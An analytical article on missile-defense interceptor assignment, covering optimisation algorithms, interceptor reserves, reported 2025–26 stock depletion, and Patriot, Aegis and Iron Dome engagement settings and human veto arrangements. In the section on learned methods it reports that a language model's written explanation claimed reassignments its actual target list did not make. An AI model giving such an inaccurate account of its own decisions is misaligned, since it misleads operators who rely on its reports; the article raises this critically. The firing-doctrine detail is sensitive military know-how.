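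Genetic search keeps a population of assignments and scores each by its expected loss. It creates a new assignment from two existing ones, its parents, by taking some interceptors' targets from one and the rest from the other. It then changes a few targets at random and keeps the better results. Suppose one parent fires both interceptors at A, with an expected loss of 1.02, and the other fires both at B, with an expected loss of 1.18. A child that takes interceptor 1's target from the second parent and interceptor 2's from the first fires one interceptor at each target, and its expected loss is 0.4.

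Researchers have often applied genetic search to this problem, but the method provides no lower bound, so a separate calculation is needed to judge how good its answers are. Kline mentions that Johansson and Falkman (2009) compared their genetic algorithm with exhaustive search, which limited the comparison to about nine interceptors against nine threats. Because genetic search is random, two runs on the same raid may give different assignments.

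### Computing without a central commander

All these methods need one computer with data on every launcher. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, propose an algorithm for launchers that know only their own interceptors. Each round has five steps:

1. Each launcher calculates how much every possible change to one of its own interceptors would reduce the total of expected loss and firing cost. A change can be a new shot, a different target or a withdrawal.
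2. It lists the changes that help and sends the list to the others, which pass it on.
3. When a launcher has every list, it merges them and accepts the change with the largest return.
4. It deletes every other change that involves the same interceptor or either of the threats affected.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the merged list is empty.

Every launcher works from the same lists, so they all reach the same assignment. The deletions are necessary because two shots at the same threat reduce the expected loss by less than the sum of their separate reductions. For a threat worth 1, shots with kill probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 together reduce the expected loss by 0.98, not 1.7. The paper proves that the effects of changes involving different threats do add up, so the launchers can accept many of these changes in one round.

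The main test used 100 random cases with up to 30 threats and 15 launchers, each with up to ten interceptors, so a round could involve as many as 4,500 bids. After one round, the new algorithm usually matched the results that two earlier distributed methods took three to six rounds to reach. But one of those methods allows only one shot per threat, a handicap that Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge, and the other accepts changes from only one launcher per round.

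The paper compares the algorithm with the true optimum only in cases with two to five threats and at most nine interceptors. The median cost was nearly optimal after one or two rounds, but the paper gives no percentage gap. It also omits run times, on the grounds that radio delay matters more than computing time.

A good median can hide failures like the one in the two-interceptor case. If each interceptor belongs to a different launcher and the objective doesn't penalize firing, the algorithm assigns interceptor 1 to A and then interceptor 2 to B. No single change reduces the loss further, so it stays at 1.0 however many more rounds the algorithm runs.

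The algorithm is also vulnerable to communication failures. Each launcher must wait for messages from all the others, although it need not be given the number of launchers. If one is destroyed or jammed, the rest need a rule for when to proceed, and launchers that proceed with different lists may choose conflicting assignments.

### Learned methods

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by playing out simulated raids. At each step it receives the tracks and the remaining stock, chooses a shot, and later receives a score based on the damage. Training makes high-scoring choices more likely. Most of the computing happens before the attack, so the trained network can respond quickly, but its choices depend on the raids in the simulator. A network trained on raids of ten missiles may handle fifty badly, and it provides no lower bound that would expose the error.

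Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, write that such networks are hard to use in safety-critical missions because they need large amounts of training data and their results are difficult to interpret. They instead tried gpt-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The simulation sent the model the previous assignment, along with distances, closing speeds, times to impact, threat levels and the priorities of the defended places. The model had to return a list giving one target for each interceptor. A separate program checked the list's format, asked again if the format was wrong, and switched to a classical method after repeated failures. Between queries, a standard guidance law steered the interceptors.

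Autenrieb and Ostermann tested one two-dimensional scenario with three defended places, ten targets that did not manoeuvre, and ten interceptors already in flight. All ten targets had been intercepted by 290 seconds, and each query took one to two seconds. They report that three classical methods performed similarly, but give no figures and leave thorough benchmarking to future work.

This is an easy version of the problem because each target gets one interceptor and each pair has a fixed cost. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm from the 1950s, finds the best assignment in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of targets. For ten targets that is on the order of a thousand steps, which take a computer a tiny fraction of a second. The language model was therefore slower than an existing exact method.

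The experiment also shows little about how much the model contributed. The procedure takes its first assignment from the Hungarian method or a random draw, and the prompt tells the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. If the run began with the Hungarian assignment, a model that copied its input might have done as well. The authors still credit the model with the good assignment at time zero.

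The paper also describes the model's decisions as interpretable. In its sample reply, the explanation mentions reassigning interceptors 4 and 8, but the list of targets is identical to the previous assignment in the sample prompt. Because the two can disagree, a program or crew should never rely on the explanation without checking the list. The paper presents this reply only as an illustration, so it does not show how often such mismatches occur.

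The study did not model kill probabilities, so it could not test the central question of how many interceptors each threat should get. It also did not test raids with more threats than interceptors, launch delays, tracking errors or targets that manoeuvre. Stronger language models have appeared since, and this result does not show how well they would do. They would still need testing on mixed stocks and large raids, where exact methods cannot finish in the time available.

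### What the test problems leave out

In Kline's random cases, every interceptor has at least a 60% chance against every threat, so even a poor pairing leaves each engaged threat with at most 40% of its value. Real launchers cannot reach every threat, and a wrong choice may leave a threat unengaged. Kline listed limited reach as a subject for future work. Norkin's example is closer to real conditions because one of its three interceptor types is useless against four of the threats, but it is a single case.

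Most of the tests also give the program the true values and kill probabilities, then score its answer with the same numbers. In use, the program has only estimates. A fairer test would add realistic errors to the tracks, let the program choose, and calculate the expected loss from the true data. The method with the smallest gap on perfect data might not have the lowest expected loss in such a test.

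A static assignment also ignores the schedule. Suppose a radar can guide six interceptors at once, each flies for 25 seconds, and the last useful launch is at 40 seconds. The defense can launch six at the start and six more at 25 seconds. The next group would have to wait until 50 seconds, so the defense cannot carry out an optimal static assignment that uses 20 interceptors. A program that first computes the assignment and then drops the launches that do not fit may do worse than one that includes the radar limit from the beginning.

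Random threats are also easier to defend against than an enemy who studies the defense. An attacker who knows that the software takes the highest return first could send a high-return target toward the only launcher that can stop a second missile. Norkin includes a version that averages over several attack plans with known probabilities, which helps when the plan is uncertain but does not cover an attacker who changes the plan in response to the software.

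### What fielded systems use

The U.S. Army's description of THAAD, discussed in the first section, gives the main steps by which the software pairs launchers with targets. It does not specify which algorithm THAAD uses, how long the algorithm may run or how close its assignments come to the optimum. Both an exact search over a few launchers and a greedy rule with a repair step would fit the description.

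Metler and colleagues described their algorithms for the Strategic Defense Initiative in much more detail, but the United States never built that system. The newer studies all used invented data, and none tested a fielded program. Kline wrote at the Air Force Institute of Technology, and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group supported the work of Mammadov and colleagues, but this military interest is not evidence that any fielded system uses their methods.

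### Checking an assignment program

A reviewer can test a program without knowing its algorithm, as long as it accepts test raids and returns its assignments. For small raids, the reviewer can find the exact answer by checking every possible assignment. Eight interceptors and five threats, with the option of holding an interceptor back, give 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible assignments, few enough to check in full for many different raids. The test set should include launchers with different reach, near ties, and threats worth far more than the rest, because random cases may contain few of these.

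Some large raids can also be solved exactly. The marginal-return rule finds the best assignment when all interceptors are interchangeable and the goal is to minimize the value of surviving threats, and the Hungarian method finds it when each threat may receive at most one shot. These cases can be used to test an assignment program. A program that fails them has a fault, because they are much easier to solve than the general problem.

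For other large raids the reviewer needs a lower bound. In the three-threat example, the bound of 3.40 shows that a plan with a loss of 3.6 is at most 6% above the optimum. A reported gap of 31% may come from a poor assignment or a loose bound, and only a better assignment or a better bound can settle which.

A separate program should recalculate the expected loss and check that the assignment stays within the interceptor stocks and each launcher's reach, because a solver can report an answer as optimal when a better one exists. When Kline ran the BARON solver on the original formula, one of his own methods found a better answer than BARON's reported optimum in 59 of 280 cases. With 40 interceptors and 10 threats, it did so in all 20 cases, and its expected loss was about 65% lower on average. When he restarted BARON from any of the better answers, it reported that answer as optimal.

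A reviewer can test stability by changing the inputs slightly and running the program again. Suppose one interceptor with p = 0.7 faces threats worth 10 and 9.9. Small track updates may keep reversing which threat is worth more, and the program may keep switching targets to reduce the expected loss by 0.07, or 0.5%. Requiring a reduction of at least 1% before switching would stop this. But if the threshold is too high, the program will keep a bad assignment after a real change, so the reviewer should also test sudden changes, such as a new missile heading for an undefended place.

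The reviewer should record how many interceptors switch targets and how much the expected loss changes. Many switches with almost no change in the loss suggest that the assignments are nearly tied. A large increase in the loss after a small error in a track is more serious.

The reviewer should time the program on the actual hardware, with the largest raid the system must handle, and stop the program at the deadline. The slowest case matters more than the average. If the program is distributed, the reviewer should also delay some messages and remove a launcher partway through a round. If it is learned, the reviewer should run the same input several times, then test raids larger than any in the training data.

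Finally, a second program can search for raids that the software handles badly. It changes the values, the arrival times and the launchers' reach step by step, and keeps the changes that widen the gap between the software's answer and the exact one. An enemy would look for the same raids. A few hours of searching may find failures that thousands of random tests miss.

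## Keeping interceptors back for later attacks

The assignment methods in the last two sections minimize the expected loss from the raid in progress. An interceptor left in its launcher does nothing to reduce that loss, so a program with no other instructions fires every available interceptor. That is right if no more missiles are coming, but in a longer campaign some of those interceptors might prevent more damage if saved for a later attack.

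Suppose a battery has four interceptors, each with an illustrative kill probability p of 0.7. One missile is approaching now, and an equally valuable one will arrive later with probability q, before any resupply. The battery has time for only one salvo at each. If it fires k interceptors now and keeps the rest, the expected number of leakers is

0.3^k + q × 0.3^(4−k).

| Fired now | Expected leakers | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
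|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0081 + q | 0.018 | 0.108 | 0.508 |
| 3 | 0.027 + 0.3q | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 0.09 + 0.09q | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.3 + 0.027q | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.314 |

Firing all four interceptors is best only while q is below about 0.03. Between 0.03 and 0.3 the battery should fire three, and above 0.3 it should fire two. Firing the third interceptor now reduces the expected number of leakers by 0.09 × 0.7 = 0.063. Keeping it as a second shot at the later missile reduces that number by q × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21q. The two reductions are equal at q = 0.3, so the best number to fire changes from three to two there.

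Firing four interceptors instead of two cuts the chance of a leaker in the present attack from 9% to less than 1%, so a reviewer who looks at one attack at a time would prefer four. But if there is a 50% chance of a second missile, firing four now almost quadruples the expected number of leakers over the two attacks. If the later missile would do v times as much damage as the present one, its probability q is replaced by qv in the comparison. A 10% chance of a missile three times as damaging therefore justifies holding back as many interceptors as a 30% chance of an equally damaging one.

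### Planning over many attacks

With several possible attacks to come, a planner can use the dynamic programming that analysts apply to shoot-look-shoot, with each stage now a whole attack. Let C_n(m) be the smallest expected loss over n remaining days with m interceptors in stock, if each day brings one missile with probability q. Then

C_n(m) = (1 − q) × C_(n−1)(m) + q × min over k of [(1 − p)^k + C_(n−1)(m − k)].

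After the last day, C_0(m) = 0. With four interceptors, p = 0.7, a missile approaching now and a 50% chance of another on each later day, the best number to fire now is two if one, two or three days remain after today, and one if four remain. With three interceptors, it is two if one day remains and one if two or more remain. The best doctrine for a campaign is therefore a table that gives the number of shots for each combination of stock and time remaining. A fixed number of shots per missile matches that table only some of the time.

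The difference C_n(m − 1) − C_n(m) is the extra loss the defense expects later if it has one fewer interceptor. A crew should fire another shot only if its marginal return exceeds this extra loss. With one interceptor left, one day to come and q = 0.5, the extra loss is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. A shot at a missile of value v returns 0.7v, so the crew should fire only if the missile is worth more than half as much as the one that may arrive tomorrow. An assignment program can apply the same rule if its objective includes a penalty for each interceptor fired, as the distributed algorithm in the last section does.

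The values of C_0(m) and q are hard to determine. Setting C_0(m) to zero treats leftover interceptors as worthless, which is wrong if another war may follow. The value of q depends partly on the enemy, who has more reason to attack a defender known to be running out of interceptors.

### A fixed sequence against an unknown number of threats

In *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* (accepted for publication in February 2025), Atkinson and Kress studied a policy that a crew could follow without such a table. Identical threats arrive one after another, and the defense starts with M interceptors and knows only the probability of each possible number of threats, W. It can fire up to K salvos at each threat, and after each salvo it sees without error whether the threat was destroyed. It uses the same sequence of salvo sizes for every threat, such as one interceptor and then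 two, and stops partway through if it runs out of interceptors. The crew never shortens the sequence to save interceptors for later threats, so the policy can perform worse than the dynamic-programming optimum.

For any sequence, the expected number of leakers from threat w onward, with m interceptors left, is

L(w, m) = (1 − p)^N + r_w × average of L(w + 1, m − X).

Here N is the most the crew can fire at this threat, X is the number it fires, and r_w is the chance that another threat follows. Replacing the first term with the average of X gives the expected number of interceptors used. Atkinson and Kress calculated both numbers for many sequences and discarded any sequence that did worse than another on both.

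If the stock cannot run out, the earlier averages for a single missile can be multiplied by the expected number of threats. In one of Atkinson and Kress's numerical cases, 10 to 20 threats arrive, the defense has 100 interceptors, and p is 0.7. With up to three shots at each threat, one look cuts average use from 45 interceptors to 24, and a second look cuts it only to 21. Atkinson and Kress suggest paying for the radar and command systems that make one look possible, but doubt that further looks are worth the cost.

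They also proved the conjecture about single shots that Templin had left open. If a crew divides N interceptors among K salvos, firing single shots before the last salvo is best whenever p is at least (N − K − 1)/(N − K). For two salvos, this is Wilkening's inequality.

As in Hong's single-salvo case, no salvo should contain more than one interceptor if the threats are certain to outnumber the interceptors. The defense can kill at most one threat per hit, and single shots achieve this because every hit kills a different threat. M interceptors that each hit with probability p therefore kill Mp threats on average. With p = 0.7, a hundred interceptors kill an average of 70 threats if fired singly but only 45.5 if fired in pairs, because a second hit on the same threat is wasted. Firing again at a survivor yields the same expected number of kills as saving that shot for the next threat.

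For attacks of intermediate size, the firing doctrine can determine whether the interceptors run out. Suppose 40 threats attack a defense that again has 100 interceptors with p = 0.7. Firing three at each threat uses up the interceptors at the 34th, and an average of 7.2 threats get through. Firing two at each lets only 3.6 through, even though a pair is less likely than a salvo of three to stop any single missile. Firing one at a time and stopping after a hit, with at most three shots per threat, lets 1.1 through and uses about 56 interceptors.

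Atkinson and Kress considered an enemy who can launch from close by, leaving the defense time for only one salvo, or from far away, which allows up to three. Launching close exposes the enemy's launchers and reduces the number of missiles it can fire. If the average number fired falls only from 18 to 12, launching close is usually the better choice, because the defense has to use full salvos and empties its launchers faster. If it falls from 18 to 6 and p is 0.7, the enemy does better from far away.

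Atkinson and Kress focused on the case where the defender doesn't run out of interceptors, because an attacker often fires fewer than ten missiles in the period of interest and a US warship typically carries 100 interceptors. But a theater's stock has to last for months. The model also assumes that all threats are worth the same and that the defender, after each look, correctly judges whether the threat was destroyed. Neither assumption held in the wars of 2025 and 2026.

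### Interceptor use and stocks in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in twelve days. The United States reportedly used more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s, the Navy's interceptor for ballistic missiles in space, according to *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Military Times' *‘Race of attrition’* (2026), also citing CSIS, put THAAD use lower, at 100 to 150.

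The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 used far more interceptors. Heavy fighting lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire in April, and resumed in July. The Pentagon publishes no stock figures. CSIS estimates them from budget and purchasing documents and updates some estimates from press reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles*. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* gave CSIS's April estimates, and an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7 gave the July ones. Officials' figures appeared in Crissy's *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (2026), in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, and in CNN reporting that Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* cited in November.

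| Whose figure | Reported by | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, April | CBS News | About 2,300 before the war, 1,050 to 1,430 fired | About 355 before the war, 190 to 290 fired |
| Pentagon, internal, April | Crissy | More than 1,200 fired | Not given |
| Officials, to mid-July | Mint | About 1,700 fired | More than 200 fired |
| CSIS, July | KIRO 7 | 2,330 before the war, 759 to 827 left | 452 before the war, 234 to 278 left |
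| CNN's sources | Gulf News | About half fired | Nearly 80% fired |

The Patriot figures for July roughly agree. If the United States had 2,330 interceptors before the war and fired 1,700, it would have 630 left. Deliveries of about 20 a month would add perhaps 90, for a total of about 720, slightly below the CSIS range. The figure from CNN's sources fits the April estimates better.

Most of the disagreement about THAAD is over how many interceptors there were before the war. Between April and July, CSIS raised its prewar estimate from about 355 to 452, while its lowest figure for the number fired by the ceasefire stayed at 190. Firing 290 of 355 would use 82% of the stock, close to what CNN's sources said, while a drop from 452 to 234 would use 48%. CSIS had warned that such estimates are difficult because purchasing records show what the Pentagon bought, not what it holds, and even delivery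 schedules need caveats.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, told CBS News that "Claims of U.S. munitions shortages are false." He gave no numbers, and the Los Angeles Times noted that neither the White House nor the Pentagon had challenged CSIS's numbers. Others in the government contradict him. Officials told CBS News that two months before the war Gen. Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, warned that stocks of Patriot and THAAD would stay strategically low until 2030. Mint reported that the Pentagon's inspector general wrote in September that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls". The Government Accountability Office described persistent munitions shortages in November, according to *US Government Accountability Office Reports Pentagon's Persistent Munitions Shortages* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the auditors at length.

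Part of the dispute is about whether to save interceptors for other wars. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, published during the April ceasefire, concluded that the United States had enough missiles to continue the war with Iran in any plausible scenario, and that the danger lay in later wars. The Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* put the American stock at less than 10% of what a long war with China would require, in a scenario that Heritage modelled itself. CSIS estimates that restoring prewar stocks will take at least three years for Patriot and four for THAAD. Someone who expects no other war in that time can set C_0 close to zero and fire freely at Iranian missiles, but anyone who fears one should set it high.

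The November updates changed little. Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories* for CSIS, described a few stocks as critically short. The Russian agency Interfax reported in *Пентагон израсходовал запасы критически важных ракет большой дальности* that a CSIS study with data to 3 November found American forces had used between a third and two-thirds of their key munitions since February. According to the study, Patriot, THAAD and the Standard Missiles had been heavily used and had no substitutes, but the total supply was still sufficient against Iran.

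### Why shots divided by missiles does not give the doctrine

In September 2026 Iran fired about 20 ballistic missiles at US forces in Jordan. US forces fired 60 to 70 Patriot interceptors and more than a dozen THAAD interceptors in response, officials told the Wall Street Journal. One of them said this was about as many as US forces had used in a full week at other times in the war. Based on the CSIS estimate of the Patriot stock in July, defending against this one attack used about 8% of the remaining interceptors of that type.

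The average is 3 to 3.5 Patriots per missile, or about four interceptors with THAAD included. Several quite different doctrines would produce the same totals, so the average doesn't show that the doctrine calls for three or four shots.

- The crews may have seen more than 20 targets. If a warhead separates from its missile and the radar cannot tell which piece is which, the software may assign interceptors to both. Two shots at each of 32 objects make 64.
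- THAAD and Patriot can engage the same missile one after the other. A doctrine of one THAAD interceptor and then two Patriots looks like three shots per missile, although neither battery fires three.
- Crews may have fired again after misses. Pairs of interceptors at p = 0.3, with a second pair at each survivor, use 60 on average against 20 missiles, and a third pair raises that to 69.
- Some missiles may have received no shots. If the crews ignored five that were going to miss the base, 65 Patriots at the other 15 make 4.3 each.

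Officials also said that Iran had varied its missiles, trajectories, manoeuvres and warheads during the war, which makes the first and third explanations more plausible without confirming either. The June 2025 figures are misleading in the opposite direction. About 230 American interceptors against 550 missiles is 0.4 per missile, but that ratio leaves out the interceptors Israel fired at many of the same missiles. To infer the doctrine, an analyst would need a log of each interceptor's target and launch time.

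### How defenders have stretched their stocks

Mark Cancian, a co-author of the CSIS estimates, told the Associated Press in July that low stocks could lead American forces, for example, to fire two interceptors at a threat instead of three. He added that the actual numbers are usually classified. At p = 0.7, this change would raise the chance that a threat gets through from 2.7% to 9% and use a third fewer interceptors.

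Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many missiles are still to come. As an example, assume a stock of 800 Patriots (about the CSIS figure for July), one salvo at each missile, missiles of equal value and p = 0.7. Firing three shots at each missile lets the fewest through if between about 200 and 285 arrive. Two shots are better from there to about 520, and one shot is better beyond that. This example treats the stock as a single pool, although the real interceptors are on several continents, and it leaves out second salvos.

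No public report confirms that the United States has made the change. In the Jordan attack, two months after Cancian's remark, crews fired at least three Patriots per missile, but for the reasons above, that figure cannot show whether they were firing two or three at a time.

The clearest report of crews firing fewer shots comes from Ukraine, where an air force officer said that they destroy certain difficult targets with one Patriot interceptor, although the rules call for two to four (UNIAN, *Украинцы сбивают баллистику одной ракетой Patriot*, April 2026). Commentators quoted by UNIAN credited the crews' skill and thought reliability had not suffered. But the officer gave no success rate and did not say whether crews hold a second interceptor ready, which would make the practice ordinary shoot-look-shoot. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in August that Ukraine did not have enough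 interceptors to protect its cities from ballistic missiles, even at one shot each.

Another way to save interceptors is to keep the expensive ones for threats that nothing else can stop. In the first days of the 2026 war, the Gulf states were firing Patriots at Iranian Shahed drones, which cost a small fraction as much, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times ran as *Gulf States in Race Against Time to Repel Iran’s Counterattack*. The United Arab Emirates alone counted 174 ballistic missiles and 689 drones in three days. The report described two or three interceptors per target as usual, and at that rate the ballistic missiles would have taken roughly 350 to 520. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann calculated that the country had ordered fewer than 1,000. Becca Wasser of CNAS predicted that the Gulf states would soon reserve Patriots for ballistic missiles and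 accept that more drones would get through. Later reports don't confirm that they did, only that they sought more interceptors and that Israel lent the Emirates an Iron Dome system with troops to operate it.

Wasser's proposal follows from the price rule. When the defense fires a Patriot at a drone, it gives up whatever that interceptor would have saved from a ballistic missile later. But the same report described drones hitting ports, a refinery and a gas plant, where a small warhead can start a large fire. The value V of a drone therefore depends on where it is heading, and a rule that sorts threats by type alone would leave the refinery undefended.

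American crews have also let some threats through without firing. In July NBC News, citing two US officials, reported that commanders order an intercept only when a missile or drone threatens American forces, critical infrastructure or allies. El Español's *EEUU selecciona qué misiles iraníes derribar* (2026) called this a change of doctrine caused by the need to save interceptors. Mail.ru's *NBC выяснил, почему военные США не сбивают часть иранских ракет* gives further details from the NBC report that make a change of doctrine doubtful. According to these, the practice dates from the first days of the war, and crews train to hold fire when a missile will land in water or a thinly populated area. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, in March, and Cancian, in July, said US forces might have to let some missiles through, but by this account they were already doing so.

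The officials said that, besides ignoring predicted misses, commanders in some cases let missiles and drones hit American bases that had no one on them. Someone had decided that the buildings there were worth less than an interceptor. The officials knew of no deaths or injuries from this practice but acknowledged the risk. The practice depends on an accurate impact prediction and a correct, current report that the base is empty.

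Israel went further toward the end of the twelve-day war in June 2025, when it rationed interceptors and allowed some civilian areas to be hit to protect strategic installations, according to the same Wall Street Journal report on the Gulf. This was preferential defense, as in the earlier air-base example, but applied to populated areas. It is the best example among these responses of a defender changing its practice during a war because its stock was running down.

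## Setting the rules and the firing mode in advance

When commanders decide to leave an empty base undefended or to keep ten interceptors for the next day, someone has to enter that decision in the battle-management software before the missiles arrive. Two old U.S. Army manuals describe this process for Patriot in unusual detail. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) goes through the settings almost screen by screen, at a time when the system was used against aircraft. *FM 44-85* (1997) covers the planning done before the settings are entered, and dates from a time when ballistic missiles had become a main concern.

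### From a commander's priorities to software settings

Under the 1997 manual, planners assess how much the mission depends on each place or unit, how easily an attack would damage it, how quickly it could recover, and how likely the enemy is to attack it. The air-defense battalion's commander recommends a ranking, and the commander of the defended force approves it. This ranking guides where the batteries go and what their crews enter. The theater air commander sets the rules of engagement, the status of the fire zones and the conditions for self-defense.

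A Patriot battalion of that period had up to six batteries. Battalion operators normally entered the settings that all the batteries shared and sent them out by data link. Each battery then added the position and direction of its own radar.

| Patriot setting | Who sets it, and when | What the crew can change during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked places to defend | The supported commander approves the ranking, and operators enter it before the battle | Switch a listed place on or off |
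| Identification criteria | The battalion, before the battle | Choose another of three scoring sets, or relabel a track |
| Fire zones | Higher headquarters directs their status, and operators enter them before the battle | Switch zones on or off, or change an area's status |
| Shots per threat | The battalion sends a method of fire with each order to engage | The battery can use another method, which sets off an alert at the battalion |
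| Reserve | Operators enter "missile cutoff thresholds" before the battle | In semi-automatic mode, the battalion's operator applies them by hand |
| Mode | The unit's standing procedures | Change the mode, or fire by hand in automatic mode |
| Time allowed for a veto | The battalion, before or during the battle | Anything from 0 to 30 seconds |

Each battery could store 16 places to defend and cover six at a time, each with a priority from 1 to 8. The software used only the order of these numbers, so priorities of 2 and 6 had the same effect as 2 and 3, whereas in weapon-target assignment the ratios between values matter. Threats to a priority 1 place went to the top of the list, and the time left to stop each threat decided the order only among threats with the same priority. A missile heading for a priority 2 place stayed below one heading for a priority 1 place, even if the crew had three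 seconds left to stop the first and sixty to stop the second. The software could skip a threat it could not engage immediately, but when the radar had little spare guidance capacity, the order could decide which place went undefended. Staff who wanted urgency to decide had to give both places the same number. Staff also had to list the battery itself, because otherwise the software did not defend it.

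The software identified aircraft by keeping a score for each track. It added points when the track met friendly criteria, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and subtracted them for hostile signs, such as jamming. It then used the total to classify the track as a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. A track that gave a valid coded reply from a military transponder was classified as a friend whatever its score. The crew could not change the points for each criterion, but it could choose between sets of points for peacetime, rising tension and war.

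The label then determined what the software could do in each zone. In a "weapons free" zone it could fire at hostile and unknown tracks, and in a "weapons tight" zone only at hostile ones. In a "weapons hold" zone it did not fire, though a person could still engage a hostile track by hand. The default status was "weapons tight".

The public manual doesn't specify how many interceptors to fire, but the numbers are available for some tests. In March 2001 and March 2004, testers fired two PAC-3 interceptors, a Patriot type built to hit ballistic missiles, at one short-range target. Both times the first interceptor hit the target and the second then destroyed itself, according to CSIS. In September 2017, Patriot fired three interceptors of a newer version in quick succession at one medium-range target, which DOT&E called a "ripple". These tests show only what the system can do, not what wartime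 doctrine prescribes.

The software enforced the reserve setting only in automatic mode, where it stopped firing at a threat when the stock no longer met the threshold for it. In semi-automatic mode, the battalion's operator had to remember the thresholds and apply them. A unit that switched to semi-automatic mode in the middle of a raid, perhaps to be more careful, also lost the automatic enforcement of its reserve.

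If kill assessment gave no clear result after a set delay, the software marked the target as a survivor by default and considered it for another shot. The Defense Science Board later recommended the same bias toward assuming survival, which wastes some shots but overlooks fewer survivors.

### Approving a launch and vetoing one

Patriot's software ranks targets in both semi-automatic and automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to press a switch to engage each target. In automatic mode, the display counts down to the launch, and the software fires at zero unless someone intervenes. A crew that does nothing because it is distracted or unsure therefore allows a launch in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

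*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) uses the common terms for these arrangements. A human "in the loop" must act before the machine continues, and a human "on the loop" watches and can step in. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defenses that could fire automatically under human supervision against attacks too fast for a person to respond to.

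According to the 1987 manual, an operator could veto a Patriot launch by relabelling the target as a friend or ordering the battery to hold fire on it. The override time guaranteed that the target stayed on the list for a set number of seconds before launch. In ten seconds, an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second would come 3 km closer, and the 600 km ballistic missile from the first section would cover 24 km, about a quarter of its last 100 km.

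Just before launch, the software challenged the target once more for a friendly reply, and a valid coded reply cancelled the engagement. If the interrogation equipment was not working, the software skipped this check and continued the engagement. After launch, an operator could still destroy the battery's interceptors in flight by shutting down the radar, but the battery then lost every target it was tracking.

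Identification and engagement had separate modes, and the Army preferred to run both automatically. A crew could combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. The crew then approved every launch, but the software had already labelled the targets hostile. This approval guarded against a wrong label only if someone checked the label independently.

These details date from 1987, before Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The software has changed repeatedly since then, so the screens, limits and defaults may all be out of date. For fiscal year 2020, DOT&E reported that one new version was in use and another was awaiting tests. It also reported a simulated engagement to test whether Patriot could launch using data from THAAD.

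### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Aegis ships hold their rules as "doctrine statements". Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, describes them as if-then rules that operators enter at a console. The conditions can cover a track's position, height, course, speed, identity and transponder reply, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. An invented example would be:

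*If an air track gives no friendly reply, flies toward the ship below 100 metres at more than 250 metres per second, and is within 25 km, then engage it.*

Before a deployment, the crew collects the characteristics of likely threats and writes both general rules and rules for particular weapons. When a track matches a rule, the software's response depends on how much the ship's command has automated. At the lowest level, the software only classifies and identifies the track. At the next level, it also computes the shot and selects a weapon, then waits for approval. At the highest level, it launches the weapon while the crew supervises.

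Montgomery reports that the Navy did not use the highest level in practice. Its doctrine statements required a person's approval before an engagement, and a keyed switch could disable the missile launchers. Operators explained in interviews that they regarded lethal force as the commanding officer's decision and did not trust the system enough to let it fire. They distrusted it partly because they did not understand how the statements interact. With 20 statements there are 190 pairs that might conflict, and a crew is unlikely to have thought through all of them.

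Montgomery thinks this caution has become dangerous. A missile flying at Mach 3, about 1 km per second, would reach the ship from a horizon 25 km away in about 25 seconds, and finding and turning the key could take much of that time. But the paper mostly describes peacetime practice. It predates the missile attacks on ships in the Red Sea that began in 2023, during which crews may well have used other settings.

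### Iron Dome's predicted-impact rule

Iron Dome, in service since 2011, does not fire at rockets that will fall harmlessly. Once the radar has tracked a rocket for long enough, the software compares its predicted impact point with a map of protected areas. Israel has published no manual as detailed as the Patriot ones, so the settings for this rule are not public.

One of those settings has to be a margin around each protected area, because the prediction is never exact. In the last section, a crew fired another interceptor only if its return exceeded the extra loss expected later from having one fewer. Let that extra loss be λ, and let the damage from a rocket that hits the town be 1. A first shot is worth firing if

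p × (chance that the rocket lands in the town) > λ.

With p = 0.7 and λ = 0.014, the crew should fire whenever the chance is above 2%. If the prediction error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 metres and the town's edge is roughly straight, the 2% threshold gives a margin of 410 metres. When interceptors are scarcer and λ is 0.07, the chance must exceed 10% and the margin shrinks to about 260 metres.

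Suppose 100 rockets fall at random over a 10 km by 10 km square with a round town of 2 km radius at its centre. About 13 will hit the town. The defense fires at about 18 with the wider margin and 16 with the narrower one, and ignores the rest. The map therefore accounts for most of the interceptors saved, and adjusting the margin changes little. A decision like Israel's in June 2025 to let some civilian areas be hit could be put into the software by changing the map or the values on it.

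The rule works for rockets because they follow a predictable path. A drone that can turn has no fixed impact point, so it needs a different rule, such as one based on its heading and its distance from protected places.

### Three tracks through one set of rules

In an invented example that combines features of several systems, a battery defends a port (priority 1) and an air base (priority 2). Its whole area is "weapons tight".

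1. If a track follows a ballistic path at more than 1 km per second, classify it as a ballistic missile and label it hostile.
2. If any other track gives a valid coded reply, label it friendly. If it gives none and first appeared over enemy territory, label it hostile. Otherwise label it unknown.
3. If a track is friendly or unknown, do not fire.
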